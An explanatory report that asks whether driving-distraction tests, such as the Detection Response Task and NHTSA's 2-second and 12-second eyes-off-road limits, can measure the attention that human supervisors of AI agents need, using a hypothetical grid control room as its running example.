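# Can driver-distraction tests measure the attention that AI agents demand of their human supervisors?

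## What does it mean to measure the attention an AI agent demands?

The attentional demand of a task is how much it occupies a person's eyes and hands, and how much planning, deciding and checking it requires. Car safety researchers measure it because a driver who is busy with a navigation screen or a phone call has less attention left for the road. A similar worry applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, with or without approval at each step. Agents make mistakes, and the supervisor, the person responsible for noticing and stopping those mistakes, has limited attention, which other work often needs too.

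In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) distinguish agents from chatbots by what the user delegates. A chatbot mostly answers questions, whereas an agent takes a goal in ordinary language, uses a language model to turn it into a plan, and carries out the plan through other software by running code, editing files and navigating websites. The user therefore delegates both the job and the judgment about how to do it. Passi and Singh, who did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, divide oversight into steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it runs and auditing its work afterwards. All three require attention, but the driving tests apply mainly to monitoring because they concern what people do from one second to the next.

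### What two tasks compete for

Driving research distinguishes between primary and secondary tasks. The primary task is the safety-critical work a person must keep up, such as driving. A secondary task is anything the person does alongside it, such as tuning a radio. *Road vehicles* (2016), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for one of the main tests of attention, limits the primary task to moment-to-moment control of the car, which includes staying in lane and reacting to a collision warning. Typing a destination into the navigation system is a secondary task, even though it serves the journey. By the same reasoning, supervising an AI agent can count as a secondary task even when the agent helps with the person's main job.

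Two tasks interfere with each other when they need the same resource, and ISO sorts resources into three levels:

- Sensory and actuator resources are the body's points of contact with the world, such as the eyes, ears, hands, feet and voice. Someone reading a text message cannot use the same eyes to watch the road.
- Perceptual and motor resources are the brain functions that run particular activities of seeing and moving. Threading a needle draws on one of them, the coordination of hand and eye (and occupies the eyes and hands as well, since most real tasks use more than one level).
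- Cognitive resources are the brain systems for planning, deciding, catching errors, overriding habits and holding information in working memory, the short-term store that people use while they think. Adding up a restaurant bill in one's head leaves the eyes and hands free but makes it hard to follow a conversation.

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on planning, deciding, error-checking and working memory, so it is one part of attentional demand. ISO treats the capacity for this sort of work as a single, strongly limited resource that is not tied to any particular sense. If so, a test that detects the load from a phone call should also detect the load from an agent's plan. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a driving test to work at a desk, but it is an inference and covers only the cognitive part of attentional demand.

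### Why car safety tests attention

Distracted driving kills thousands of people a year in the United States, but the exact number is uncertain. *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), records 3,208 deaths that year in crashes involving a distracted driver, and an estimated 315,000 injuries. These figures rely on police reports, and some jurisdictions' forms have no field for distraction. An estimate for 2019 that drew on observation of drivers on the road put the deaths at 10,546, roughly three times the police-based count in a typical recent year. Most of this distraction has nothing to do with dashboards, since the category also includes eating and talking to passengers. But manufacturers can redesign dashboards, and to do so they need a way to tell which tasks take too much attention. NHTSA's voluntary guidelines for electronic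 devices in cars (2013) set out tests for this and recommend that manufacturers block any task that fails them whenever the car is being driven.

Three measures of driver distraction matter here. In the Detection Response Task (DRT), a person presses a button at each light or vibration while doing something else, and slower or missed presses are a sign of higher cognitive load. The 2-second glance threshold applies to the length of a single glance, which is one continuous look away from the road. Total eyes-off-road time is the combined length of all glances while doing a task once, and NHTSA recommends a limit of 12 seconds.

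Glance measures came first, but they miss the driver who operates a voice-controlled device with both eyes on the road and has little thought to spare for driving. ISO cites voice interfaces, head-up displays and controls that work by touch among its reasons for standardising the DRT. The measures also differ in how closely they are tied to crash risk. NHTSA chose to measure glances because research had linked looking away from the road with crashes, and it found no such established link for the alternatives it considered, such as how well drivers keep their lane. ISO warns that DRT results do not translate directly into crash risk. It gives the example of a driver who watches a pedestrian for several seconds, which takes hardly any thought but is plainly dangerous. A good DRT score therefore cannot make up for a bad glance score, in a car or presumably anywhere else.

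### Three ways of working with AI

"Working with AI" covers at least three arrangements, and the driving tests do not fit them equally well.

In the most familiar case, assistance, a person does critical work and consults an AI system on the side, as a programmer reading code might ask a chatbot what a difficult passage does. White, Rose and colleagues (2026) ran the DRT on students in this position in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*. Assistance is structured much like driving with a navigation system. The person has a main job and a device that is supposed to help with it, and we can ask how much attention the device takes from the job.

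In dedicated supervision, the person's whole job is to watch the agent, approve its steps and correct it. The comparison with a distracted driver fails here because watching the agent is the primary task, not a distraction from it. The DRT standard expressly excludes the demands of the primary task, although it acknowledges that someone might adapt the method to measure them. This would be easy to try, since the standard includes a version for use at a desk, in which people do only the DRT and the task under test. But slow responses would be hard to interpret because, unlike a driver distracted by a device, a dedicated supervisor who responds slowly may be directing attention exactly where the employer wants it.

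In divided supervision, a person supervises one or more agents while doing other critical work. As in driving, the person's own work is the primary task, and the agent is a secondary task that competes with it for attention. But a driver who forgets about the radio loses only the music, whereas a supervisor who forgets about an agent may let through a serious mistake. Neglecting either task can therefore be dangerous in divided supervision, while in a car nearly all the danger is on the road. NHTSA's guidelines also rest on the principle that the driver, not the device, should set the pace. A driver can leave a radio half-tuned and come back to it later, but an agent with permission to act may carry on while its supervisor is busy with other work.

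In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. Most kept to between two and four sessions at a time, and three was the most common number. They usually started another agent while waiting for one to finish. A developer with five or six sessions going described being "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". The study recruited people because they worked this way, all from a single research organisation, so the interviews cannot show how common the habit is, but they do show how readily these developers fill waiting time with a second task. Developers may also have more waiting time to fill, since Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, was working for longer stretches on its own.

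These developers also show that the boundary between the arrangements is not sharp. Someone who runs four agents and does nothing else is strictly a dedicated supervisor, but each agent competes with the other three for that person's attention. It is therefore reasonable to ask how much attention one agent takes from the others, a question that does not apply when someone supervises a single agent full-time.

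### A grid operator and an agent

In a hypothetical example of divided supervision, an operator in an electricity grid's control room watches a network display that shows the load on each line, the voltage at each substation and any alarms. Watching this display is the primary task. On a second screen, an AI agent diagnoses faults and prepares switching actions, which are instructions to connect or disconnect equipment to reroute power. The operator has to check each plan and stop the bad ones.

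Suppose a storm brings down a power line and its load shifts to neighbouring lines, overloading one of them. The agent proposes to relieve the overloaded line by disconnecting another. Reading the plan imposes a visual load, because the operator must look away from the network display. Judging it imposes a cognitive load, because the operator must remember the state of the network and work out where the power will go next. Accepting or rejecting the plan briefly occupies a hand. Meanwhile, the voltage starts to sag in another part of the network. An operator concentrating on the plan may miss the sag, while one who keeps watching the display may approve a plan that overloads a further line. A test that measured only how well the operator monitors the display would detect the missed sag but not the mistaken approval.

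Researchers have built most of the pieces of this scene. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which repairs faults on a computer model of a network. In one run it takes a line out of service, finds the voltage too high at two points, lowers the generators' output settings, recalculates the flows and confirms that no violations remain. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a language model to write switching plans for when a safety shutoff has forced lines out of service, in a format meant to be easy to verify. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) surveys several designs that deal directly with the human's role. Among them are GAIA, which only gives advice and leaves the decision to human dispatchers, and DrAgent, which sets out its fault analysis step by step so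 that operators can inspect it, a safeguard that also gives them more to read.

Actual control rooms have not gone this far. After an October 2026 meeting on AI at the US grid operator PJM, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". The article instead lists uses such as forecasting, outage planning and operator training. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) surveyed 15 grid operators in the Nordic countries, who reported that a more volatile power system needs more active balancing. They regarded automation as essential but worried about stress and reliability, partly because they had experienced an overload of tools before. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that operators would have to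 supervise an agent while their primary task is already growing.

### Too much demand and too little

A supervisor is overloaded when the demand is too much to keep up with, and underloaded when it is too little to keep them engaged. On the night of the storm, with a new plan arriving every minute, the grid operator risks overload. Three quiet weeks later, after the agent has been right every time, the operator risks underload and may approve a plan with barely a look. Hallsworth argues in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that the same person can face both problems on the same day, and that the two call for almost opposite remedies. Passi and Singh add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because it makes complacency easy. The driving measures grew out of concern about devices that take too much attention, and whether they can also detect a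 supervisor who is giving too little is a separate question.

The standard way to ask people how hard they are working is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. According to NASA, people rate a task on six scales (mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration), and a weighted average of the ratings gives the overall score. This score measures workload as the person perceives it. The DRT doesn't rely on that perception because it times a button press, so the two measures can disagree, and a disagreement alone doesn't show which is right.

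A researcher could already fit the grid operator with a DRT device or time every glance away from the network display, and the results would look like those from a car. But the 12-second limit was written for drivers, and NHTSA judges new tasks against a familiar one, tuning a car radio by hand. Neither the limit nor the radio task has an obvious counterpart in a control room, where the secondary task can itself cause an accident. This leaves open which parts of the driving tests also apply to supervisors.

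## How does the Detection Response Task work, and what does a slow response show?

The DRT is the easiest of the three driving measures to move from a car to a desk, because its standard covers testing without driving. ISO published the standard in 2016 and confirmed it unchanged after a review that ended in April 2025.

The test is based on the assumption that a demanding task leaves people with less attention for anything else, even a light or vibration that takes no effort to interpret. Researchers therefore compare each person's button presses with and without the task.

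### Timing signals and presses

A new signal starts every 3 to 5 seconds, at random intervals, so participants cannot learn the rhythm and press in advance. Each signal stops when the participant presses the button, or after 1 second if they do not. The button is a small switch worn on a finger or thumb, and drivers usually press it against the steering wheel.

ISO counts a press as a valid response, or hit, if it begins between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal starts. A press in the first 100 milliseconds is premature, because nobody reacts that fast. If two presses fall inside the window, only the first counts. A signal with no press by 2,500 milliseconds counts as missed. Signals start at least 3 seconds apart, so the windows never overlap.

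Each run produces a mean response time over all hits and a hit rate, which is the share of signals that got a hit.

### Three ways to deliver the signal

In the head-mounted version, a small red light sits on a stalk 12 to 13 centimetres from the eye, slightly above and to one side of the line of sight. The light moves with the head, so it stays in view when the participant looks around. The remote version uses a light in a fixed place, such as the top of the dashboard, or a shape on a simulator screen. It needs no headgear, but participants may miss the signal just because they are looking away. The tactile version replaces the light with a small vibrator, usually on the shoulder, which people can feel wherever they are looking.

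The signal should not compete with the task for the same sense. In *Detection-Response Task*, a review of the method, Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018) recommend using lights only with devices that need little looking, and avoiding vibration when the device itself vibrates. They also favour a tone-based version, which ISO has not standardised.

Response times from different versions of the test are not interchangeable, so 450 milliseconds may not indicate the same load in two different laboratories. Stojmenova and Sodnik report that people with no other task respond fastest to sounds, then to vibrations, and slowest to lights. But Ranney, Baldwin and colleagues (2014), in *Detection Response Task (DRT) Evaluation for Driver Distraction Measurement Application*, generally got slower responses to vibrations than to lights. Signal strength also affects response time, which may explain part of the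 disagreement.

The tactile version seems best for the grid operator who reads an agent's plans on a second screen. A light above the network display would be out of view whenever the operator turned to the plan, so a slow response could come from looking away rather than from thinking hard. The operator might miss a tone among the control room's alarms.

### Choosing a baseline

Some people are simply quicker than others, so a response time means little without a baseline from the same person. The standard describes four set-ups, each with its own baseline:

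- Without driving, the participant does only the DRT and the task under test, in a parked car, in a mock-up of one or at a desk. The baseline is the DRT alone.
- In surrogate driving, the participant also does a simple stand-in for driving, such as steering a cursor or watching a film of the road. The baseline is the DRT with the stand-in.
- In a driving simulator, the baseline is the DRT while driving the same simulated route.
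- In a real car, on a closed track or an open road, the baseline is the DRT while driving.

In the last three set-ups, the participant does the primary task in both conditions, so the difference between the conditions shows what the secondary task adds. ISO also wants participants to have similar experience of the secondary task, since a novice has to think about steps that an expert does by habit. ISO leaves the detailed protocol and the statistics to the researchers.

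The desk set-up would suit a first test of an AI agent. The operator would do the DRT alone, and then again while reviewing the agent's plans. But surrogate driving is a closer model of divided supervision, because it includes a primary task. A recording of the network display could replace the film of the road, and the operator would watch it for voltage problems while the agent's plans arrived. Either test would take the DRT beyond cars. *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment* already presents such tasks as a cheap and simple way to gauge the state of people at work.

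### How missed signals can hide load

Suppose the grid operator takes the test at a desk for two minutes. Signals come every 4 seconds on average, so there are about 30 of them. With nothing else to do, the operator answers all 30, in 400 milliseconds on average. The operator then does two more runs while checking an agent's switching plans, which are short in the first run and long in the second. These invented results show how the scores can mislead:

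| Run | Answered in 500 ms | Answered in 1,000 ms | Missed | Mean response time | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short plans | 24 | 6 | 0 | 600 ms | 100% |
| Long plans | 24 | 0 | 6 | 500 ms | 80% |

The operator did worse with the long plans, missing six signals altogether, but mean response time makes the short plans look more demanding. It rises by 200 milliseconds with the short plans and by only 100 with the long ones, because the six slow responses count toward the average and the six misses, which have no response time, do not. The mean can therefore understate load when the load is high enough to cause misses.

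Misses don't seem to be very slow responses that ran out of time, so giving each one a long response time, say 2,500 milliseconds, would not correct the average. *Cognitive Workload Measurement and Modeling Under Divided Attention* (Castro, Strayer and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which even the slowest responses came well before the next signal could start, with nothing to suggest a tail of still slower ones. It concludes that participants either had not registered the missed signals or had not acted on them. Researchers therefore need to read response times and misses together.

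How much missed signals distort the average response time depends on how many people miss. In a simulator study, *Modeling cognitive load effects of conversation between a passenger and driver* (Tillman, Strayer and colleagues, 2017), drivers missed no signals when they drove in silence, 4.7% when they talked to a passenger and 3.5% when they talked on a hands-free phone. Misses at that rate barely distort the average. The distortion could be larger in harder conditions. Ranney and colleagues assumed a hit rate of 80% for driving when they estimated how many responses a short test would yield.

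### How well the test separates tasks

NHTSA's 2013 guidelines covered devices that drivers operate by eye and hand, and the agency also wanted a test for voice controls. For that purpose, Ranney and colleagues had 48 drivers do all three versions of the DRT in two settings. In a simulator, they followed another car at a constant distance, and in an identical parked car, they did no driving. They did the DRT for three minutes at a time, both without a secondary task and with each of three. Two were memory tasks with spoken digits. In the "0-back" task, drivers repeated each digit as they heard it, and in the harder "1-back" task, they repeated the digit before it. The third task was tuning a radio by hand.

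Responses were fastest without a secondary task, slower with the 0-back task, slower still with the 1-back task and slowest with the radio. The DRT therefore ranked the two memory tasks in the right order. The radio result is harder to interpret, because tuning a radio also occupies the eyes and a hand. NHTSA uses radio tuning as its benchmark for judging how long drivers look away from the road, so a task treated as tolerable on one measure can be the most demanding on another.

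The tactile version distinguished between the tasks slightly better than the others in the simulator, and gave the most consistent results across two groups of 24 drivers. In the parked car, the three versions did equally well. Ranney and colleagues also compared the full three minutes with shorter stretches of the same runs. Two minutes worked best, especially for groups of 24, the size used in NHTSA's guidelines. Shorter stretches contain too few signals; 15 seconds can include four at most.

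That is a practical problem for testing agents. If a supervisor takes ten seconds to approve an action, the DRT delivers only two or three signals in that time, so a tester would have to present many approvals in a row, just as the drivers tuned the radio repeatedly. But a steady stream of approvals is more like the grid operator's work on the night of the storm than on an ordinary day, so the test might not show how much attention a single approval takes.

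In the parked car, drivers caught nearly every signal whatever else they were doing, so hit rates were close to 100% and could not distinguish the tasks (a ceiling effect). Response time still could, and it was slightly more sensitive than in the simulator. A desk test would probably have to rely on response time alone. Having few misses reduces the risk of doing so, because the average then covers nearly every signal. The risk is greater in divided supervision, where a demanding primary task could cause more misses.

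### What happened with voice controls

Ranney, Baldwin and colleagues then ran a larger study for NHTSA, *Detection Response Task Evaluation for Driver Distraction Measurement for Auditory-Vocal Tasks* (2019). They tested 192 drivers with the remote and tactile versions, again with and without driving. The drivers entered destinations, dialled phone numbers and tuned the radio by voice. They also did the 1-back task, which the researchers chose to represent an acceptable load, and a 2-back task, repeating the digit from two places back, which represented an unacceptable one. The DRT results supported the view that the 2-back task is too demanding and that acceptable tasks should demand less. This gives a rough upper bound on the load for drivers, though a supervisor's work may call for a different one.

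Some tasks were more demanding when drivers fitted them around the driving than when they did them without a break in the parked car. The 2019 study therefore favoured the simulator, even though the 2014 study had found response times slightly more sensitive without driving. The same could happen with agents. Someone who only reads an agent's plans can keep the whole problem in mind, whereas an operator who keeps turning back to the network display has to remember where they left off each time. A desk test with no primary task might therefore underestimate the load of supervising an agent alongside other work.

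The study also examined whether slow DRT responses go with slow braking, which matters because ISO warns against inferring crash risk from DRT results. Drivers followed a car that sometimes braked, and the results gave "some support" for a connection, but speeds and following distances varied too much for a stronger comparison. Attentional load had a small effect on braking when the car ahead braked unexpectedly, and none when drivers expected it. This is some evidence that the DRT reflects readiness for surprises, but it does not show how many crashes a given slowdown in DRT responses would cause, or how many bad plans an operator would approve.

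### Does the test measure thinking or just being busy?

If the DRT specifically measures cognitive load, responses should slow down when a task needs more thought and stay the same when it only needs more looking. Young, Hsieh and Seaman tested both predictions in *The Tactile Detection Response Task*, with 16 people in a laboratory and 15 on the road. Moving from the 0-back to the 1-back task slowed responses by 90 milliseconds in the laboratory and 135 on the road. Participants also searched a screen for a circle slightly larger than the rest, and making the circle harder to find did not slow responses.

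This suggests that the tactile version could measure the effort of judging an agent's plan without also measuring the effort of scanning a screen. But the evidence has two weaknesses. People found the circles faster in the easy search and so pressed more keys, 94 in two minutes against 67 in the hard one, and the extra pressing may have slowed their DRT responses enough to hide a real difference. They also set their own pace and took more than three times as long over each hard search, which may have left them enough attention for the signals.

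Participants respond to the DRT with a hand, so a task that also keeps the hands busy can delay the response even if it takes little thought. In its standard, ISO therefore advises caution with any task that needs one or more inputs a second.

### Slower processing or more caution?

Even when cognitive load clearly causes a slow response, it can do so in more than one way. Evidence-accumulation models treat each press as the end of a small decision. After a signal starts, evidence that it is there builds up unevenly in the brain, and the person presses once there is enough. In the simplest version of the model:

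mean response time = t0 + a/v

Here t0 is the fixed time it takes to register the signal and move the finger. The threshold a is the amount of evidence the person needs before pressing, so it measures caution. The rate v is how fast evidence builds up, and it represents how fast the person processes the signal.

Suppose a person has a fixed delay of 150 milliseconds, and evidence builds up at a rate of 4 per second until it reaches a threshold of 1. The evidence takes 250 milliseconds to reach the threshold, so the mean response time is 400 milliseconds. If a second task slows the mean to 520 milliseconds, the threshold may have risen to 1.48 or the rate may have dropped to 2.7, since 1.48/4 and 1/2.7 are both about 0.37 seconds. The mean alone can't show whether the person has become more cautious (a higher threshold) or is processing the signal more slowly (a lower rate).

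To tell a higher threshold from a slower rate, researchers look at how the individual response times are spread. In this model, with the random variation in the evidence set to 1, the standard deviation of the response times is the square root of a/v³, which is 125 milliseconds in the example. Raising the threshold increases it to about 152 milliseconds, while cutting the rate increases it to about 225, because slow processing produces many more very late responses. Tillman and colleagues describe the differences in real data as relatively subtle. They collected about 200 signals per person in each condition, which took 14 minutes. A two-minute run has only 30 signals, which is few for this kind of analysis.

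Three studies have tried to find out which quantity changes. The earliest, by Ratcliff and Strayer (2014), used a simulated braking task instead of the DRT. According to Tillman and colleagues, talking on a phone changed the drivers' processing speed, their caution or both, but the model could not show which. Processing speed could vary from one trial to the next in the model, so several combinations of values fitted the data equally well.

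Tillman and colleagues then used the DRT itself with pairs of students in a driving simulator. Drivers responded in 466 milliseconds on average when they were silent, 502 when they talked to a passenger and 505 when they talked on a hands-free phone. In the model that best fitted these results, drivers slowed down because they were more cautious, with thresholds about 20% higher during conversation. Models based on slower processing fitted clearly worse. The researchers found this surprising and called for further tests.

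Castro and colleagues had twenty students use a steering wheel to follow a moving ball on a screen while responding to DRT signals. In half of the runs, the students also counted backwards in threes. Counting slowed their responses by nearly 150 milliseconds. It lowered their processing speed and made them more cautious, and the added caution accounted for about 60% of the slowing from these two causes. The fixed delay became slightly shorter, which offset part of the slowdown.

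Both DRT studies found that people become more cautious under load, but only the study that used backwards counting found that they also process information more slowly. This may be because counting backwards is harder and more continuous than conversation. *Dynamic Workload Measurement and Modeling Driving and Conversing* (2023) points out that the conversation study combined speaking and listening, although load may rise and fall as people take turns, so its averages may have hidden differences between the two.

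If a supervisor responds slowly because of slower processing, that suggests the agent is using up capacity the supervisor needs for other things. Greater caution may instead reflect a choice about priorities. Tillman and colleagues suggest that busy drivers may deliberately put the DRT last, after attending to traffic. A grid operator who did the same during a storm would get a poor DRT score while still watching the voltage closely.

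Castro and colleagues provide some evidence on this point because they also measured how accurately people steered. People with slower processing tended to steer less accurately, while caution was barely related to steering accuracy. The link with processing speed was clearest in a harder version of the DRT, in which people had to decide whether a light was bright or dim. It was weak and uncertain in the standard version. Only 17 people had usable steering data, so the finding is suggestive at most. But if it holds up, the ordinary mean response time combines processing speed, which matters for the primary task, with caution, which may not.

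### Does the test disturb the work?

The DRT is itself a task, requiring about 15 presses a minute, and the evidence on whether it interferes with driving is mixed. Tillman and colleagues, citing earlier research, consider it to have little or no measurable effect. Castro and colleagues did find an effect, using a steering task designed to be more sensitive than ordinary driving measures. Adding the standard DRT increased steering error by about 9%, while counting backwards increased it by only about 3% on average. They regard the DRT's effect as usually too small to matter on a real road.

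Stojmenova and Sodnik asked people to hold a constant speed on a simulated motorway. The DRT did not change their average speed, but it made their acceleration less steady, and their speed too when the signals were lights or vibrations. People also took longer to complete a memory task when they had to respond to signals. Their pupils, which widen with mental effort, did not change noticeably, and the researchers concluded that the DRT adds no cognitive load. That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The longer task times suggest that the DRT did add some load, and pupil size may be too coarse a measure to detect it.

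The simplest way to reconcile these findings is that the disturbance is real but so small that only fine-grained measures detect it. It may be larger for a supervisor. Experienced drivers keep their speed steady largely by habit, whereas checking a switching plan means holding several facts in mind at once, and a buzz every four seconds could easily make the operator lose track. Testers can check for this by having people do the same work with and without the DRT and comparing their times and mistakes. Otherwise, they might blame the agent for delays that the test caused.

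### Applying the test to AI supervision

The DRT's formal scope fits well when someone consults an AI system alongside critical work, but typing makes the results harder to interpret. Almost anyone types faster than one keystroke a second, so slow responses during typing may only show that the hands were busy. Researchers could analyse reading and thinking time separately from typing time, or have people speak to the system. They could also have people respond to the DRT with a foot. The standard version uses a button, but Stojmenova and Sodnik mention earlier studies in which people responded by speaking or by tapping the brake pedal.

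Dedicated supervisors may type very little, since much of their work is reading and occasionally approving something. But watching the agent is their primary task, so a tester would have to adapt the method. The tester could use the DRT alone as the baseline and compare one agent with two, or a short plan with a long one. A slow response would still not show whether the supervisor was overloaded, absorbed in the work or bored. *Underload on the Road* describes drivers who responded more slowly in a partly automated car than when they drove themselves.

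Divided supervision is the closest match to the situation the standard was written for. The baseline is the operator's DRT score while doing only their own work. A good score could still be misleading. In Young and colleagues' experiment, people responded to the signals just as quickly during the hard visual search as during the easy one, but they took 5.4 seconds over each search instead of 1.6 and made four times as many errors. An operator could similarly keep a good DRT score by taking longer over each plan or by checking it less well. If the agent does not wait, the operator can only check less well, so a tester would have to record the operator's decisions as well as the button presses.

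## Where do the 2-second and 12-second eyes-off-road limits come from?

Glance measures can detect a driver who is looking at the wrong thing, which the DRT misses. NHTSA's 2013 guidelines set pass-or-fail limits of 2 and 12 seconds for these measures. Both limits come largely from how long people look away from the road while tuning a car radio, and they are less closely linked to crashes than they appear to be. This matters because such round numbers would be easy to borrow for AI agents.

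### The three criteria

To test a task, a laboratory recruits 24 drivers, half of them women, with six people in each of four age groups. They have never used the device before, but they practise until they feel comfortable with it. In a driving simulator, they then follow a car at 50 miles an hour, about 70 metres behind it, and do the task once. An eye tracker, or someone watching a video of the driver's face, times every glance away from the road ahead. NHTSA recommends that manufacturers block the task during driving unless it meets all three of these criteria:

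- For at least 21 of the 24 participants, no more than 15% of glances (rounded up) last longer than 2.0 seconds.
- For at least 21 of the 24, the mean glance lasts no more than 2.0 seconds.
- For at least 21 of the 24, the glances add up to no more than 12.0 seconds.

The guidelines allow some glances longer than 2 seconds, and none of their criteria sets a maximum for a single glance. The U.S. Department of Transportation made the 2-second limit sound stricter than it is when it summarized the new guidelines as two seconds at a time and twelve seconds in total.

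NHTSA wants manufacturers to block some tasks outright rather than test them, including watching videos, typing messages, reading web pages and following text that scrolls by itself. Many AI agents report their progress as text that scrolls past while they work. NHTSA would rule out such a display on a dashboard, however little time it took to read. A control room could hardly adopt the same rule, because reading what the agent plans to do is part of the supervisor's job.

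### Why the limit comes from a radio

NHTSA based the 12-second limit on radio tuning because it saw no general agreement on how much distraction is too much. It had not found that driving becomes dangerous after 12 seconds of looking away. The car industry had already used radio tuning as the benchmark in its own guidelines. Drivers had been tuning radios for decades, researchers had studied the task closely, and it was about the most demanding thing people did with conventional car equipment. The industry regarded it as a level of distraction that new devices should not exceed, but not as harmless, since radio tuning appears in crash records.

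NHTSA ran two studies of how long drivers look away from the road while tuning a radio. In a simulator, 90 people tuning the radio of a 2010 Toyota Prius looked away for 8.80 seconds on average. The 85th percentile was 11.97 seconds, so 85% of them looked away for that long or less. On a test track, 43 people aged 45 to 65 tuned the radios of five cars, and the 85th percentile across all 218 trials was 12.1 seconds. NHTSA therefore set the limit at 12 seconds.

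The 2-second figure is further from the track data than the 12-second figure. The study's report, which NHTSA published, derived a limit of 1.3 seconds for single glances, then rounded both limits to multiples of 2 seconds to make them compatible with another test. The rounding hardly changed the limit on total time, but it raised the single-glance limit by more than half. The industry had already reached 2 seconds by rounding up 1.9 seconds, the 85th percentile for a single glance in a 1988 study of radio tuning.

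The 85th percentile is partly a convention borrowed from traffic engineers, who use it to set speed limits. In a comment on the draft guidelines, Paul Green asked why that made it suitable for distraction. NHTSA replied that the limit should protect the great majority of drivers, which an average would not do, and that a limit based on the slowest person would depend too much on outliers.

A more serious problem is that some radios keep drivers' eyes off the road longer than others. In *Need for Revised Total Eyes-Off-Road Criterion in the NHTSA Distraction Guidelines*, Richard Young reanalyzed the track data for each of the nine radio-tuning tasks separately. The 85th percentile ranged from 8.0 seconds for a Chevrolet Impala's tuning knob to 15.8 seconds for a Cadillac's. Four of the nine tasks failed the 12-second criterion, even though their data had been used to set it. The two newest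 cars had the quickest radios and supplied 72% of the trials, which pulled the overall figure down. Young also cites experiments on real roads in which the 85th percentile was closer to 20 seconds.

With different radios, then, the limit might have been 8 or 16 seconds. In response to similar complaints about its draft, NHTSA pointed out that it had tested five cars because radios vary, and that no critic had offered data from a more representative sample. This is a fair defence of the procedure, but the 12-second limit still depends on which cars were in the sample as well as on how much distraction drivers can tolerate. Anyone choosing a reference task for AI agents will face the same problem.

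### The industry's 20 seconds and Japan's 8

Before 2013, the main US guidelines came from a trade group, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, and allowed a total of 20 seconds looking away from the road. The Alliance had also started from radio tuning, but it had no direct measurements of this total, so it combined results from two studies from the 1980s. The 85th percentile was 1.9 seconds for the length of a glance in one study and 9.4 for the number of glances in the other. The Alliance rounded these up to 2 and 10 and multiplied them.

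NHTSA called this a statistical error. To reach 20 seconds, a driver would have to make an unusually large number of glances and also keep their average length at a level that only 15% of single glances exceed. Very few people would do both, especially if drivers who take longer looks need fewer of them. A more realistic estimate combines a high value for one quantity with an average value for the other. The old studies allowed NHTSA to do this in three ways:

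| Length of a glance | Number of glances | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 s (mean, 1987 study) | 9.4 (85th percentile) | 10.34 s |
| 1.44 s (mean, 1988 study) | 9.4 (85th percentile) | 13.54 s |
| 1.90 s (85th percentile, 1988 study) | 6.9 (mean) | 13.11 s |

The three estimates average 12.33 seconds, which NHTSA rounded to 12. The exact match with its own studies is partly due to luck and rounding, since the estimates are more than 3 seconds apart. But all of them are well below 20 seconds, so the criticism of the Alliance's method holds.

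Carmakers also objected that nobody had shown a 12-second limit to be safer than a 20-second one. NHTSA replied that the exact shape of the relationship between risk and time spent looking away did not matter, because all the studies found that risk rises with that time. This supports choosing 12 seconds over 20, but it equally supports choosing the 8 seconds that a road safety group asked for over 12.

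The group took this figure from the guidelines of Japan's carmakers. Those guidelines limit drivers' average total eyes-off-road time to 8 seconds, while NHTSA's 12-second limit applies near the top of the range of drivers' totals. NHTSA estimates that an average of 8 seconds corresponds to an 85th percentile of about 10.5, so the Japanese limit is stricter than NHTSA's, though by less than the two numbers suggest. The Prius radio, with its average of 8.80 seconds, would narrowly fail the Japanese test. But the Japanese guidelines set no limit on single glances, so a task that needed one unbroken 8-second look would pass in Japan and fail in the United States.

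NHTSA argued against lower limits because driving is often monotonous and drivers with too little to do may become drowsy. It also feared that drivers who could not use a navigation system would turn to paper maps, which might distract them more. Young similarly argues that drivers may pick up their phones if the car's own screen is locked. Strict limits on an agent's display could likewise lead supervisors to open the agent on another device.

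### Testing with shuttered goggles

Simulators are expensive, so NHTSA also accepts the occlusion test, which needs no driving. Participants do the task while wearing goggles that alternately open and close for 1.5 seconds each, to imitate a driver who keeps looking back at the road. They can keep using the controls while the goggles are closed. Each person does the task five times, and their score is the average total time the goggles were open. A task passes if at least 21 of 24 people score 12 seconds (eight openings) or less.

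NHTSA originally proposed a limit of 9 seconds for the occlusion test because, in theory, a driver spends the first half-second of a 2-second glance moving the eyes from the road to the device, so only three-quarters of the glance is useful. But when NHTSA compared the test with simulated driving in 72 people, the open time was roughly equal to the time drivers spent looking away. A second study supported this result, and the agency raised the limit to 12 seconds.

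Chrysler disliked the method because people's hands tended to drift while they could not see, which does not normally happen in a car. NHTSA thought such worries "more theoretical than real" and valued the test because it was cheap and repeatable.

The goggles would be just as easy to use at a desk. The operator in the grid control room could read an agent's switching plan through them, then a similar plan without them. The difference in viewing time would show how much time the interruptions add, and therefore how well the plan suits someone who has to keep looking back at the network display. But because the goggles force the operator to look away every 1.5 seconds, the test can't show how long the operator would have read before choosing to look away.

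### How a 5-second glance can pass

The simulator test lets people look for as long as they like, but a driver can still pass it despite a long glance. Young raised this problem in his comments on the draft guidelines. Suppose a driver makes seven glances of 1 second and one of 5 seconds. The glances total 12 seconds and average 1.5 seconds, and only one in eight (12.5%) is longer than 2 seconds. The driver meets all three criteria, although at 50 miles an hour the car travels more than 110 metres during the long glance. By the same arithmetic, six glances of half a second and one of 9 seconds would also pass.

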